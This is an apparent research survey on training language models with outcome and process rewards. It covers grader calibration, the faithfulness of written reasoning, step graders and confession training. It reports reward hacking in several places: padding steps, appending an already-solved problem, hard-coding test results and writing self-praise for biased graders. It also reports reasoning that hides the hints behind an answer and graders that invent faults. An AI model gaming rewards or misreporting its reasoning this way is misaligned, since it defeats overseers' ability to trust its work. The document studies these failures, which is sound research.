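The calibrated grader did about as well as the answer key. On the answers the model wrote during training, the calibrated grader had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the ordinary one. It is less clear that better calibration improved the trained model. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each setting only once, so the 1.3-point difference in accuracy between the two graders could be noise. A large grader may also have passed on knowledge that a small model lacked.

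The grader was less well calibrated on hard problems and on code. On problems that the untrained model mostly failed, the grader gave answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. In a separate test, it read programs without running them, and only 74% of those it scored above 90% were correct. Adjusting the grader with 100 labelled programs lowered its ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

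Agnihotri and Kapoor measured the grader's calibration and the trained model's accuracy, but not the trained model's expressed uncertainty. The reward gives the model no reason to admit ignorance. The grader's second option is that the answer is "wrong, missing, or not stated", so "I don't know" should earn close to 0, and a guess with almost any chance of being correct should earn more on average, as with an answer key.

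A trainer could combine such a grader with the confidence-scoring reward of Damani and colleagues by weighting the rewards for a right and a wrong answer by the grader's probability that the answer is right. The model would then learn to state the grader's probability as its own confidence. If the grader were accurate, this method would reward honest confidence even without an answer key. But on the hard mathematics problems, it would teach the model to claim about 28% confidence on average when only 17% of its answers were right.

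## Studies of the written reasoning: right answers reached by invalid steps

An outcome-only reward ignores the reasoning, so a rising reward doesn't show whether the written reasoning is sound. Researchers have to read it or run experiments on it to find out.

Yu and colleagues published an example of a correct answer reached by invalid reasoning. The problem is to find the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. After outcome-only training, a model described the region as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). Two of those corners lie outside the region, but the triangle's area, half of 6 × 1.5, is also 4.5, so the answer earns full reward.

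Three properties of written reasoning matter here:

- Validity: the steps are correct. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) counts contradictions, invalid transformations and unsupported jumps as failures, even if the final answer is right.
- Sufficiency: a reader could reach the answer from the steps.
- Causal role: the model used the steps to reach its answer.

The triangle solution is invalid but sufficient, since anyone who follows it gets 4.5. A solution consisting only of "find where the lines cross, then work out the area" contains no mistake but isn't sufficient. Reading either text doesn't show whether it caused the model's answer. The model may have calculated 4.5 from the triangle, or it may have already been likely to answer 4.5 and written a triangle that fits.

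### Measuring causal role and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues turned their experiment of cutting the reasoning short into a score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). They cut the text after each token and measure how probable the model's eventual answer is at that point. They then compare this with the answer's probability after the full reasoning:

CIR = average over all cuts of JS(probability at the cut, probability at the end)

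JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer has a 90% probability at every cut, the reasoning changes nothing and CIR is 0. If the probability is 10% during the first half of the text and 90% during the second half, the divergence is 0.53 (with base-2 logarithms) for half of the cuts and 0 for the rest, so CIR is about 0.27.

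CIR can be low even when the model used the reasoning to reach its answer. If the model works out the answer in the first fifth of the text and spends the rest checking it, the same probabilities give a CIR of only 0.11.

The other score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), requires a second model. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the reasoning and give the remaining text to GPT-4o-mini twice, once with the question and once without. They tell it to follow the steps and add nothing of its own. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. They call this a permissive test, because reasoning can pass with steps missing. Like the first score, SR doesn't measure validity, since reasoning with false steps can also pass, as the triangle solution probably would.

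### What happened as accuracy rose

Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained on 20,000 examples of each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can check.

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17, so the decline was not general. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Tasks that started with high scores tended to keep them. The rank correlation between initial and final scores was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

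Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of tasks with smaller gains. On the hardest level of the MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The triangle solution comes from that run, so both scores can improve while a solution remains wrong. Yu and colleagues present the solution as an example of clearer and more detailed reasoning.

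On the low-scoring tasks, the written reasoning often shrank to a vague plan. When asked to transform a matrix in several steps, the model listed the operations without carrying any of them out. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, Llama's reasoning after training consisted of the words "reasoning process here", which the model had copied from the instructions.

To test whether such text helped the models answer correctly, Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer immediately, with no reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the models that wrote reasoning were on average about 5 points less accurate than those that didn't. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. This comparison doesn't depend on where in the text the model reached its answer. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not seem to cause the uninformative text, because Dr. GRPO,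 a variant without that step, produced equally uninformative text on the puzzles they compared.

### Two attempts to repair the reasoning

Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on worked solutions that OpenAI's o3-mini had written as if teaching a student. They used only the reasoning in these solutions, without the final answers. The approximate scores at the end of reinforcement learning were:

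| Worked solutions in the warm-up | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the warm-up and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Reasoning could therefore help on these tasks, but the model had not found a useful way to reason on its own. Similarly, some models never learned to abstain without a warm-up.

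The other remedy needs no worked solutions. Yu and colleagues added either CIR or SR to the outcome reward, with equal weight. Adding either score generally raised both, and accuracy ended about the same as with the outcome-only reward. A model could inflate its SR by copying the question into its reasoning, so they also tested a stricter version that deletes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

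But a reward for CIR favours any text that the answer depends on, whether or not the text is true. One task asks for the smallest number of swaps that makes a string of ones and zeros alternate. A model trained with the CIR reward described a sensible method, then listed 39 numbers, including 992 and 210, that it had made up rather than calculated, and answered 557. The answer may well have depended on those numbers, but the model's lists would fit a string of about 20 characters, which could never need more than ten swaps.

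### The argument that right answers reward valid reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding only correct final answers improves reasoning even though the reasoning itself isn't graded. Valid reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the right answer, so attempts that use it receive higher rewards on average, and training makes them more common.

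Let α be the chance that an attempt with valid reasoning gets the right answer, β the same chance for flawed reasoning, v the share of attempts with valid reasoning, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. For a large group of attempts, Wen and colleagues derive these average advantages in GRPO:

- Valid reasoning: (1 − v)(α − β) ÷ σ
- Flawed reasoning: −v(α − β) ÷ σ

Suppose half of the attempts at a question use valid reasoning, and that valid attempts reach the right answer 90% of the time (α) and flawed ones 30% of the time (β). If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, the average reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation (σ) is about 0.49, so valid attempts have an average advantage of +0.61 and flawed ones −0.61. The result holds only if α is greater than β on the question, the group of attempts is large enough to give stable averages, and the group contains both right and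 wrong answers.

The theorem is about averages. In this example, a flawed attempt that happens to reach the right answer gets an advantage of +0.82, the same as a valid attempt that does. Training discourages flawed reasoning only through the flawed attempts that reach a wrong answer.

#### Counting only answers with correct reasoning

Given enough attempts at each problem, an untrained model often solves at least as many problems as the trained one, which seems to count against this kind of training. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's successes were flukes, so their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved in K attempts only if at least one attempt has both a right answer and correct reasoning.

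The untrained model got one problem right by luck. It had to find a limit on the squared diagonal of a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. It assumed that the rhombus was a square, which would make the squared diagonal 960. It then used the wrong coordinates for a corner, which halved the result to 480, the right answer.

The study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained using the *DAPO* method. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning in each solution three times. The original model caught up on the ordinary Pass@K measure as the number of attempts grew, but the trained model stayed well ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The gap was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, and training did not improve results on Minerva, a set with many physics problems.

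The comparison may overstate the improvement in validity, because the judge also had to reject reasoning with missing steps or incomplete justification. A model that learned to write out more of its working would score higher even if its steps were no more accurate.

Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and judged the model's reasoning throughout. The share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the start. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. This is likely because GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt in a group has the correct answer, so it doesn't discourage flawed reasoning in those attempts.

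### When luck and shortcuts break the argument

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that α may not exceed β where a model has picked up a bias that happens to give the right answer. Training could then reinforce the bias. A shortcut can also gain when their condition does hold, because "flawed reasoning" covers both ordinary mistakes and tricks that usually work. Suppose a model's attempts at a question divide as follows:

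| Reasoning | Share of attempts | Right answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 50% | 90% | +0.49 |
| Ordinary mistakes | 30% | 10% | −1.21 |
| Shortcut | 20% | 95% | +0.60 |

Flawed reasoning as a whole reaches the right answer 44% of the time, compared with 90% for valid reasoning, so the theorem applies. Training still favours the shortcut most, because it removes only the mistakes that lead to wrong answers.

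Rewarding answers that are right by luck can also fail to improve a model. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied mathematics problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, about 26% of these problems became easier during training. Another 30% did not, although the model sometimes answered them correctly and received the reward. The model never answered a further 24% correctly. Giving every problem the same proportion of correct attempts in each update did not close the gap between the first two groups.

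GPT-5-mini rated the reasoning behind the right answers. The ratings rose considerably on the problems that the model learned, but started low and stayed low on those it failed to learn. One of the problems it failed to learn asks for the volume of a three-dimensional region in which no coordinate is negative. The model described the region as a flat square, gave two of its corners negative coordinates, calculated an area of 256 and divided by 8 for no valid reason, which gave the right answer, 32. The model earns a reward for a coincidence like this but learns nothing from it that works on the next problem. Accuracy on these problems stayed below 10%, so training did not entrench a successful shortcut, but it also failed to produce the improvement that the theorem predicts.

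Flawed reasoning behind right answers is common in small models. *Beyond Correctness* reports that Claude found flaws in 26% of the correct responses it checked from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2026), human annotators read solutions to 100 problems that four models with 1.5 billion parameters had all answered correctly. The annotators did not know which model had written each solution. For the model trained with outcome-only GRPO, 32% of the solutions contained an uncorrected error or did not adequately support the answer. Adding a reward for reasoning that resembled the model's other attempts lowered this to 18%. The audit did not include the model from before training, so it does not show whether training increased or reduced flawed reasoning.

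### Planting an error in the reasoning

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning instead of cutting it short. They had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 questions, in areas ranging from programming and mathematics to law. They placed the argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as if that model had written it, and let the model continue. They counted only cases where the planted argument contradicted the model's original reasoning.

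Suppose a model originally chose B and the planted argument favours C. To pass, the model must meet two conditions. Its reasoning and answer must agree with each other, or it must point out the error that made it change course. The planted argument must also change either the conclusion of the reasoning or the final answer. The model can respond in several ways:

- It continues to argue for C and answers C. This passes, although the answer is wrong.
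- It continues to argue for C and answers B without explanation. This fails, because the reasoning and the answer disagree.
- It points out the error, argues for B and answers B. By the published formula this fails too, because neither the conclusion nor the answer has changed.

The last case is a weakness in the measure, since a reader would want errors to be corrected openly. But Han and colleagues found that most failures came from answers that did not match the reasoning.

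Across twelve open models, about half of the tested cases failed. Pass rates were lowest in programming (24%) and mathematics (28%), where outcome-only rewards are common, and highest in legal questions (70%). Accuracy had no significant relationship with passing the test after controlling for differences between models and tasks.

They also compared versions of two models released at different stages of training:

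| Training after pretraining | MiMo-7B: passed | Olmo-3-7B: passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 66% |
| Supervised | 60% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 59% | Not tested |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 46% | 51% |

Adding reinforcement learning to supervised training lowered the pass rate by 14 points for MiMo and 10 for Olmo. Han and colleagues suggest that this may be because the rewards favour correct answers and the right format without requiring the reasoning to match the answer. That is plausible, but reinforcement learning on its own left MiMo's pass rate almost unchanged. Training for right answers may also have made the models better at recovering from a bad start, which this measure penalizes even when the model explains the recovery. The combined pass rate doesn't show how much of the fall came from each kind of failure.

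### Hints that influence an answer but go unmentioned

Researchers also test the causal role of written reasoning by adding a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". If the model switches to A, presumably because of the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues used such a test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and cautioned against relying on written reasoning alone to monitor a model.

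Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small models, with hints that were the professor's opinion, an entry in the question's metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option. For every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80% of the responses that switched to the hinted answer did not mention the hint.

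They dispute the conclusion that such reasoning is unfaithful, because reasoning can leave out one influence and still help produce the answer. To test this, they took responses that didn't mention the hint and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. They also sampled many responses to each question. Gemma-3-4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor's hint in at least one of 16 responses, but extra samples made little difference for the metadata and the black squares.

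This shows that the rest of the reasoning can still be relevant when it omits the hint, but it is less reassuring about honesty. A person usually reads only one response, so an admission that would have appeared in another doesn't help them. Readers will also judge a scientific argument for A differently once they know that the model changed its answer to match a professor's opinion.

The experiment did not compare models before and after outcome-only training, so it cannot show whether such training makes these omissions more common. Zaman and Srivastava cite Chua and Evans (2025), who found that models trained to reason at length did better on the hint test. This suggests that at least some training of this kind makes omissions less common.

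### How much depends on the grading model

Most of these results rely on a language model to read the reasoning, and the researchers checked their graders in different ways:

| Study | Grader | Task | Check on the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | o3 | Identify which answer a passage supports | Score of 0.95 out of 1 (F1) against human labels |
| Zaman and Srivastava | gpt-oss-20b | Decide whether the reasoning mentions a hint | 80% agreement with the researchers |
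| Son and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | Label reasoning valid, self-corrected or flawed | 79% agreement with human labels (kappa 0.67) |
| Yu and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Follow the reasoning to an answer | Correlation of 0.97 with GPT-4.1-mini |
| Wen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Decide whether the reasoning is correct | Manual review of difficult cases |

Identifying which answer a passage supports is easier than finding a subtle error in a proof, so a good result on one task is weak evidence of ability on the other. The correlation between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini shows that the SR scores are consistent, but two models from the same company may share weaknesses. Wen and colleagues calculate that requiring three favourable verdicts makes false approvals much rarer. Their calculation assumes the verdicts are independent, but a judge unfamiliar with a theorem may miss the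 same error all three times.

A capable reader can find false steps, contradictions and gaps in written reasoning. In the triangle solution, for example, anyone can confirm that (3, 3) lies outside the region. But the text cannot show which calculation inside the model produced the answer. To test whether the written reasoning influenced the answer, researchers have to alter the reasoning or the question and see whether the answer changes. Claims about actions outside the text, such as running a program, need a different check, because a consistent account may describe a program that the model never ran.

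## Training experiments that grade the steps or the model's account of its errors

The rewards that Yu and colleagues added for reasoning did not check whether the steps were true. Years earlier, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had compared feedback on the steps themselves with feedback on final answers, using GSM8K's school-level word problems.

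DeepMind researchers trained several versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. One version learned only from final answers. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, the researchers trained it on those with the right answer, and they repeated the process. Another version learned to imitate complete solutions that people had written. For each version, human raters then looked for false steps in solutions to 200 problems. All of these solutions had the right final answer.

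| Training | How the model's final solution is chosen | Wrong answers | False steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Grading model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Solutions that the grading model prefers | Grading model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then solutions that the grading model prefers | Grading model | 12.7% | 3.4% |

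In one problem, a man uses six face masks a day, and the model had to work out how many he uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12.

The grading model in the table was trained to predict, after each step, whether the solution would end in the right answer. Its training labels came only from final answers, yet its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time and with those labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a false step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad method can more easily produce a result that people rate highly.

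The gap between 19.8% and 11.4% is less certain than it looks, because the raters often disagreed. If an error counts only when both raters see it, the figures are 7.9% and 4.8%. The gap also doesn't show that rewarding answers damages reasoning. When the researchers took the model trained on human-written solutions and trained it further on final answers, false steps rose only from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model trained on answers alone may have produced worse steps because it had seen just five worked solutions, all in its prompt.

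Sound steps may also help a system decide when to abstain. When a grader trained on human judgements of the steps scored the answers, withholding the lowest-scoring 30% cut the error rate from 14.1% for all answers to 2.7% for the rest. For every 100 questions, this withholds about 12 wrong answers and 18 right ones. The same procedure cut the error rate to about a fifth for models trained on human-written solutions, but only to a third for the model trained on final answers.

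### Choosing training examples with a step grader

*Beyond Correctness* reports that adding a step grader's average score to the reward for a right answer made models worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.3% on five mathematics sets with the combined reward and 49.9% with the outcome-only reward. For a small Llama model, the figures were 15.7% and 23.6%. Responses became long and repetitive, because extra steps that the grader scored highly raised the average. A step grader is trained on a fixed collection of solutions, but a model in training soon writes solutions unlike any of them, and the grader may score these wrongly.

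The method proposed in the paper, PROF, uses the step grader only to select attempts:

1. The model attempts a problem 16 times, for example, and an answer key marks each attempt.
2. The step grader scores every step. Each attempt gets its average step score, minus a deduction if it has only one step or too many.
3. The trainer keeps eight attempts, as close as possible to half right and half wrong. Among the right attempts, those with the highest step scores stay. Among the wrong ones, those with the lowest scores stay, or a random selection.
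4. GRPO trains the model on the eight attempts with the ordinary outcome-only reward.

A high step score never adds to the reward, so the model gains much less from padding its answers with extra steps. Padding can still help a correct attempt be selected as one of the eight, which is presumably why the method deducts points for too many steps.

PROF raised the Qwen model's average accuracy to 51.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flawed reasoning in 6% of the right answers, compared with 8% after outcome-only training. The improvement is small partly because the filter has limited accuracy. When PROF discarded the lower-scoring half of the right attempts, it removed 66% of the flawed ones, while a random choice would have removed about 50%. The filter also removes no right attempts when they are rare. If only three of 16 attempts are right, it keeps all three, however bad their reasoning.

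The untrained model's rate was 26%. If the two audits are comparable, most of the improvement therefore came with the outcome-only reward, as expected from Wen and colleagues' argument.

### Padding and other ways to raise a step score

A step grader can work as the reward if the trainer uses only its overall verdict. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter grader to explain whether each step of a solution is right and then answer yes or no for the whole solution. They used the yes or no as the reward, with no answer key. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached an average accuracy of 47.4% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 43.9% when an answer key gave the reward. On three of the sets, accuracy was 41.1% with this grader and 33.5% with one that gave its verdict without first checking the steps in writing.

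Rewarding individual steps was easier to exploit. One formula gave 60% of the weight to the verdict on the final answer and 40% to the share of steps that were right. A solution with a wrong answer and three correct steps out of four earns 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30. If the model splits the same correct work into 19 smaller steps, 19 of 20 steps are right and the reward rises to 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. The model learned to split simple operations in this way. Another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model responded by putting its whole solution into a single step.

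*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the logarithm of a step's probability of being correct as one possible process reward. Summing this reward over a solution also favours solutions with few steps. Ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct total −0.51, while one such step scores −0.05. Depending on the scoring rule, a model can therefore gain by leaving steps out of its written working or by padding it.

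Before Rahman and colleagues restricted the format, the model learned to append to its answer an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The grader judged the appended solution and gave it full marks, while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero.

Rewarding true steps can also encourage useless ones. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* used a grader that checked whether each sentence of the reasoning was faithful to a supplied text. The model began to write sentences that passed the check but added no information, so the paper added a penalty based on each sentence's similarity to the closest earlier one.

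*Reward Granularity in RLVR* tested mixtures of the two kinds of reward on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. The process reward was the share of steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. GPT-4o helped classify the errors. In the table, accuracy was measured on the full GSM8K test set, but the other columns are based on only 45 questions.

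| Reward | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Difference from reference length, in steps | Steps that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 | 77% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 | 64% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 | 84% |

Training with process reward alone produced the most correct answers but the worst reasoning, with long solutions that often contradicted themselves. The abstract says these solutions were more valid and closer to the reference length, but the paper's results show the opposite. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the answer, so process reward also partly checks the answer, which makes the high accuracy less surprising.

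The mixture did best on everything except accuracy. But its lead over the untrained model in valid reasoning was slight, at two questions in 45, because 56% of the untrained model's reasoning was already valid. A mixture with 10% process reward reached 49.3% accuracy, lower than with the outcome-only reward. Because each setting was run only once, these results can suggest that a process reward needs to be combined with some reward for the answer, but they can't establish the right proportion.

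### Leaps to the right answer

General step graders may miss the false steps that matter most. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, looked at how Qwen3-4B reached right answers by unsound reasoning after outcome-only training. They sorted the faults into six types:

- generalizing from a few cases
- making an error that happens not to affect the answer
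- ignoring a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero
- assuming something convenient without proof
- getting the right number by coincidence
- leaping to the right result with no derivation, which they call a "miracle step"

One problem asks for all pairs of functions that satisfy a complicated equation. The model tried two simple pairs, found contradictions, and then wrote down the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checked the pair for n = 1 and declared it the only solution.

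To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was on the list for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps and 63% of those whose solutions had other faults. The model may have memorized answers during pretraining, which would explain the difference. The evidence is only a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, and some answers may be easier to guess.

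Their remedy is a checklist for each problem, like those used to grade open-ended answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the checklists, which require, for example, an explicit link between steps or a proof that no other solution exists. A 4-billion-parameter grader then learned to score solutions from 0 to 10 against the checklist, and this score replaced the outcome-only reward.

| Fault behind a right answer | Outcome-only reward | Checklist reward |
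|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | 175 | 50 |
| Ignored condition | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumption | 213 | 167 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

On AIME 2024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had a right answer and sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. As a side effect, solutions became longer and more detailed, which left more room for small mistakes (last row of the table).

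Mang and colleagues argue that the added length is not padding, because longer responses were less likely to pass their check (a correlation of −0.24). That is weak evidence, since harder problems tend to produce both longer responses and more errors. Gemini wrote the checklists, scored the solutions used to train the grader, and judged the final results. Its judgements agreed well with human ones (an F1 score of 0.90), and the researchers found no sign that it favoured their model. The trained grader was less reliable, and 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks still had a flaw.

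Grading with a checklist discourages unjustified leaps, but it doesn't reward the model for admitting them. A solution that ends "I think the answer is 1003, but I can't derive it" would lose the same points for the missing derivation as a solution that hides the gap.

### A proof writer that grades its own proof

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, did build a reward for admitting flaws. Their model writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language, for which there is no final answer to check. They trained it in four stages:

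1. **A grader.** Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). A grading model then learned to list a proof's faults and give a score. Its reward was 1 minus the gap between its score and the mathematicians' score.
2. **A check on the grader.** This reward had a loophole, because a grader could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Mathematicians therefore rated the grader's analyses too, and another model learned to predict their ratings. The grader's reward became its earlier reward multiplied by this quality rating.
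3. **A proof writer.** The writer attempted olympiad-style problems, and the grader's score served as its reward.
4. **A self-assessment.** When the writer had to judge its own proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the grader easily found faults. The researchers therefore began to reward the judgement as well as the proof.

The reward in the last stage is

0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × (1 − gap between claimed and actual score) × quality of the self-assessment

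It is zero if the response breaks the required format. The actual score comes from the grader. If the text of the self-assessment gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

| Grader's score for the proof | Writer claims 1 | Writer claims 0.5 | Writer claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

With a fatally flawed proof, denying the flaw earns nothing and admitting it earns 0.24. But the writer gains nothing by failing on purpose. Suppose it has a 10% chance of a complete proof and otherwise fails entirely. If it tries and claims a score of 0 either way, it earns 0.76 × 0.1 + 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.29 on average, which is more than the 0.24 it would earn by failing on purpose. So the rule meets Tan and colleagues' best-effort condition, at least in this simple case.

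The self-assessment term does not reward a precise statement of doubt, because it uses the absolute difference between the model's score for its own proof and the grader's score, which isn't a proper scoring rule. If a proof is either complete or hopeless and the model is unsure which, it therefore earns the highest expected reward by reporting the likelier result as if it were certain, unless the quality rating penalizes the missing doubt.

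The effect on training also depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose two of four attempts are complete proofs with accurate self-assessments. The other two are flawed, and one admits the flaw while the other denies it. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.24 and 0, which average 0.56. Both flawed attempts are below average, so GRPO discourages the text of both, including the honest admission, though it discourages the denial more. If all four proofs fail and only some admit it, the admissions are above average and training reinforces them. An outcome-only reward would give no signal in that case.

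Later rounds needed less human work. For each new proof, the grader wrote many analyses and the checking model examined the faults they reported. A proof received a low score only if the checking model confirmed enough of the analyses that gave that score, and a full score if it confirmed none of the reported faults. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labels entirely.

The finished model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using a very large search. Shao and colleagues say that on problems it didn't fully solve, it typically identified the real faults in its proofs. When the model chose the best of 32 proofs by its own scores, the chosen proofs were much better than average.

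Both findings suggest that the self-assessments are informative, but neither isolates the effect of the reward. Shao and colleagues don't report a training run without the self-assessment term or the rate of false claims before and after training. The instructions may also have helped, since they tell the model that a wrong solution presented as correct is the worst possible response and that "it's totally ok" to present unresolved faults. The evidence for the check on the grader is also limited. The average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the same model supplied the reward and measured the quality.

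### Confessions with a separate reward

DeepSeek's reward adds the scores for the proof and the self-assessment, so a model that honestly admits its proof is bad can still receive a low total reward. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), by Joglekar and colleagues, instead has the model follow its main answer with a confession, a separate report on its own conduct. The reward for the confession depends only on honesty and does not affect the reward for the answer.

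Suppose a model passes a program's tests by hard-coding the expected results and earns a reward of 1. If admitting this cancelled the reward, the model would gain by concealing it. When the test result and the confession are rewarded separately, the model keeps the test reward whether or not it confesses, and it earns the confession reward only by being honest. This removes a motive to conceal the cheating, but the model still has a motive to cheat.

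*Split Personality Training* (2026) summarizes the result as a low rate of false negatives, meaning the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. A model could achieve that by confessing to everything, so the figure is useful only together with the rate of false confessions. Confessions also can't be expected to cover errors the model can't notice. For example, a model that learned the wrong opening date for the bridge can sincerely report that it did nothing wrong.

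Training for confessions might also make the model's main answers worse, because it changes the same weights that produce them. *Split Personality Training* proposes avoiding this by putting the honest reporting in a small set of added weights, which are switched off while the model writes its main answer.

Supervised training can also teach a model to admit errors. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a set of 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions. Each question appears once with a true answer and once with a false one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model learns to reply honestly. Half of the answers are true, so a model can't fit the examples by always confessing. According to *Split Personality Training*, models trained this way also became more willing to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests, even though the training questions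 were about school-level facts.

### Invented faults

Rewarding a model for finding faults can lead it to report faults that don't exist. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a grading model earned more reward the more of the human critics' points it covered, and it learned to write far too many criticisms. The researchers then changed the measure to penalize superfluous criticisms, but after long training the grading model repeated identical criticisms.

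*Honesty Is a Race* includes an experiment on models that judge computer programs. A model received a fixed reward for calling a program correct, whether or not it was, or a larger reward for calling it buggy and supplying an input that made it fail. When the expected reward for trying to expose a bug was twice the fixed reward, two code models recognized correct programs about as often as before training. When it was three times the fixed reward, they recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs.

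Calling a correct program buggy earned no reward in this experiment, because no input can expose a bug that isn't there. The models had learned to say "buggy" on the buggy programs and began saying it about correct ones too, much as the models in Che and colleagues' experiment learned to abstain on hard questions and began abstaining on easy ones.

Strict grading also causes more valid proofs to be rejected. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a proof grader that, like DeepSeek's, was trained using a model that checks its analyses. The grader reads each proof eight separate times and accepts it only if it passes every time. This catches subtle errors that a single reading would miss. But if each reading had an independent 5% chance of rejecting a valid proof, the grader would reject 34% of valid proofs. A proof-writing model trained with such a grader would sometimes get a higher reward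 for claiming that a valid proof has a flaw.

### Pleasing the grader

When a model grades the reasoning or the self-assessment, the model being trained can also learn to write whatever that grader scores highly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested this with deliberately biased graders. When the grader favoured self-praise, its scores kept rising during training, while an unbiased grader's scores fell or levelled off. The timing varied widely between biases, so a short trial run might not reveal the problem.

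Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can also make that reasoning less candid, because the model can avoid the penalty by leaving something out without changing what it does.

### Cost

An answer key takes almost no work to apply, while grading steps requires either people or a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues collected human judgements of 1,560 solutions, and a later public collection contains about 800,000 step judgements but covers only 12,000 problems. Rahman and colleagues replaced the people with 16 automatic checks on each of 64,000 solutions, or about a million checks. Mang and colleagues used only one call to Gemini per problem, to write a checklist, and estimate that having Gemini grade every step directly would have taken about 200 calls. Their method still requires a much stronger model than the one being trained, and problems that the stronger model can solve.

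## Observations of released models

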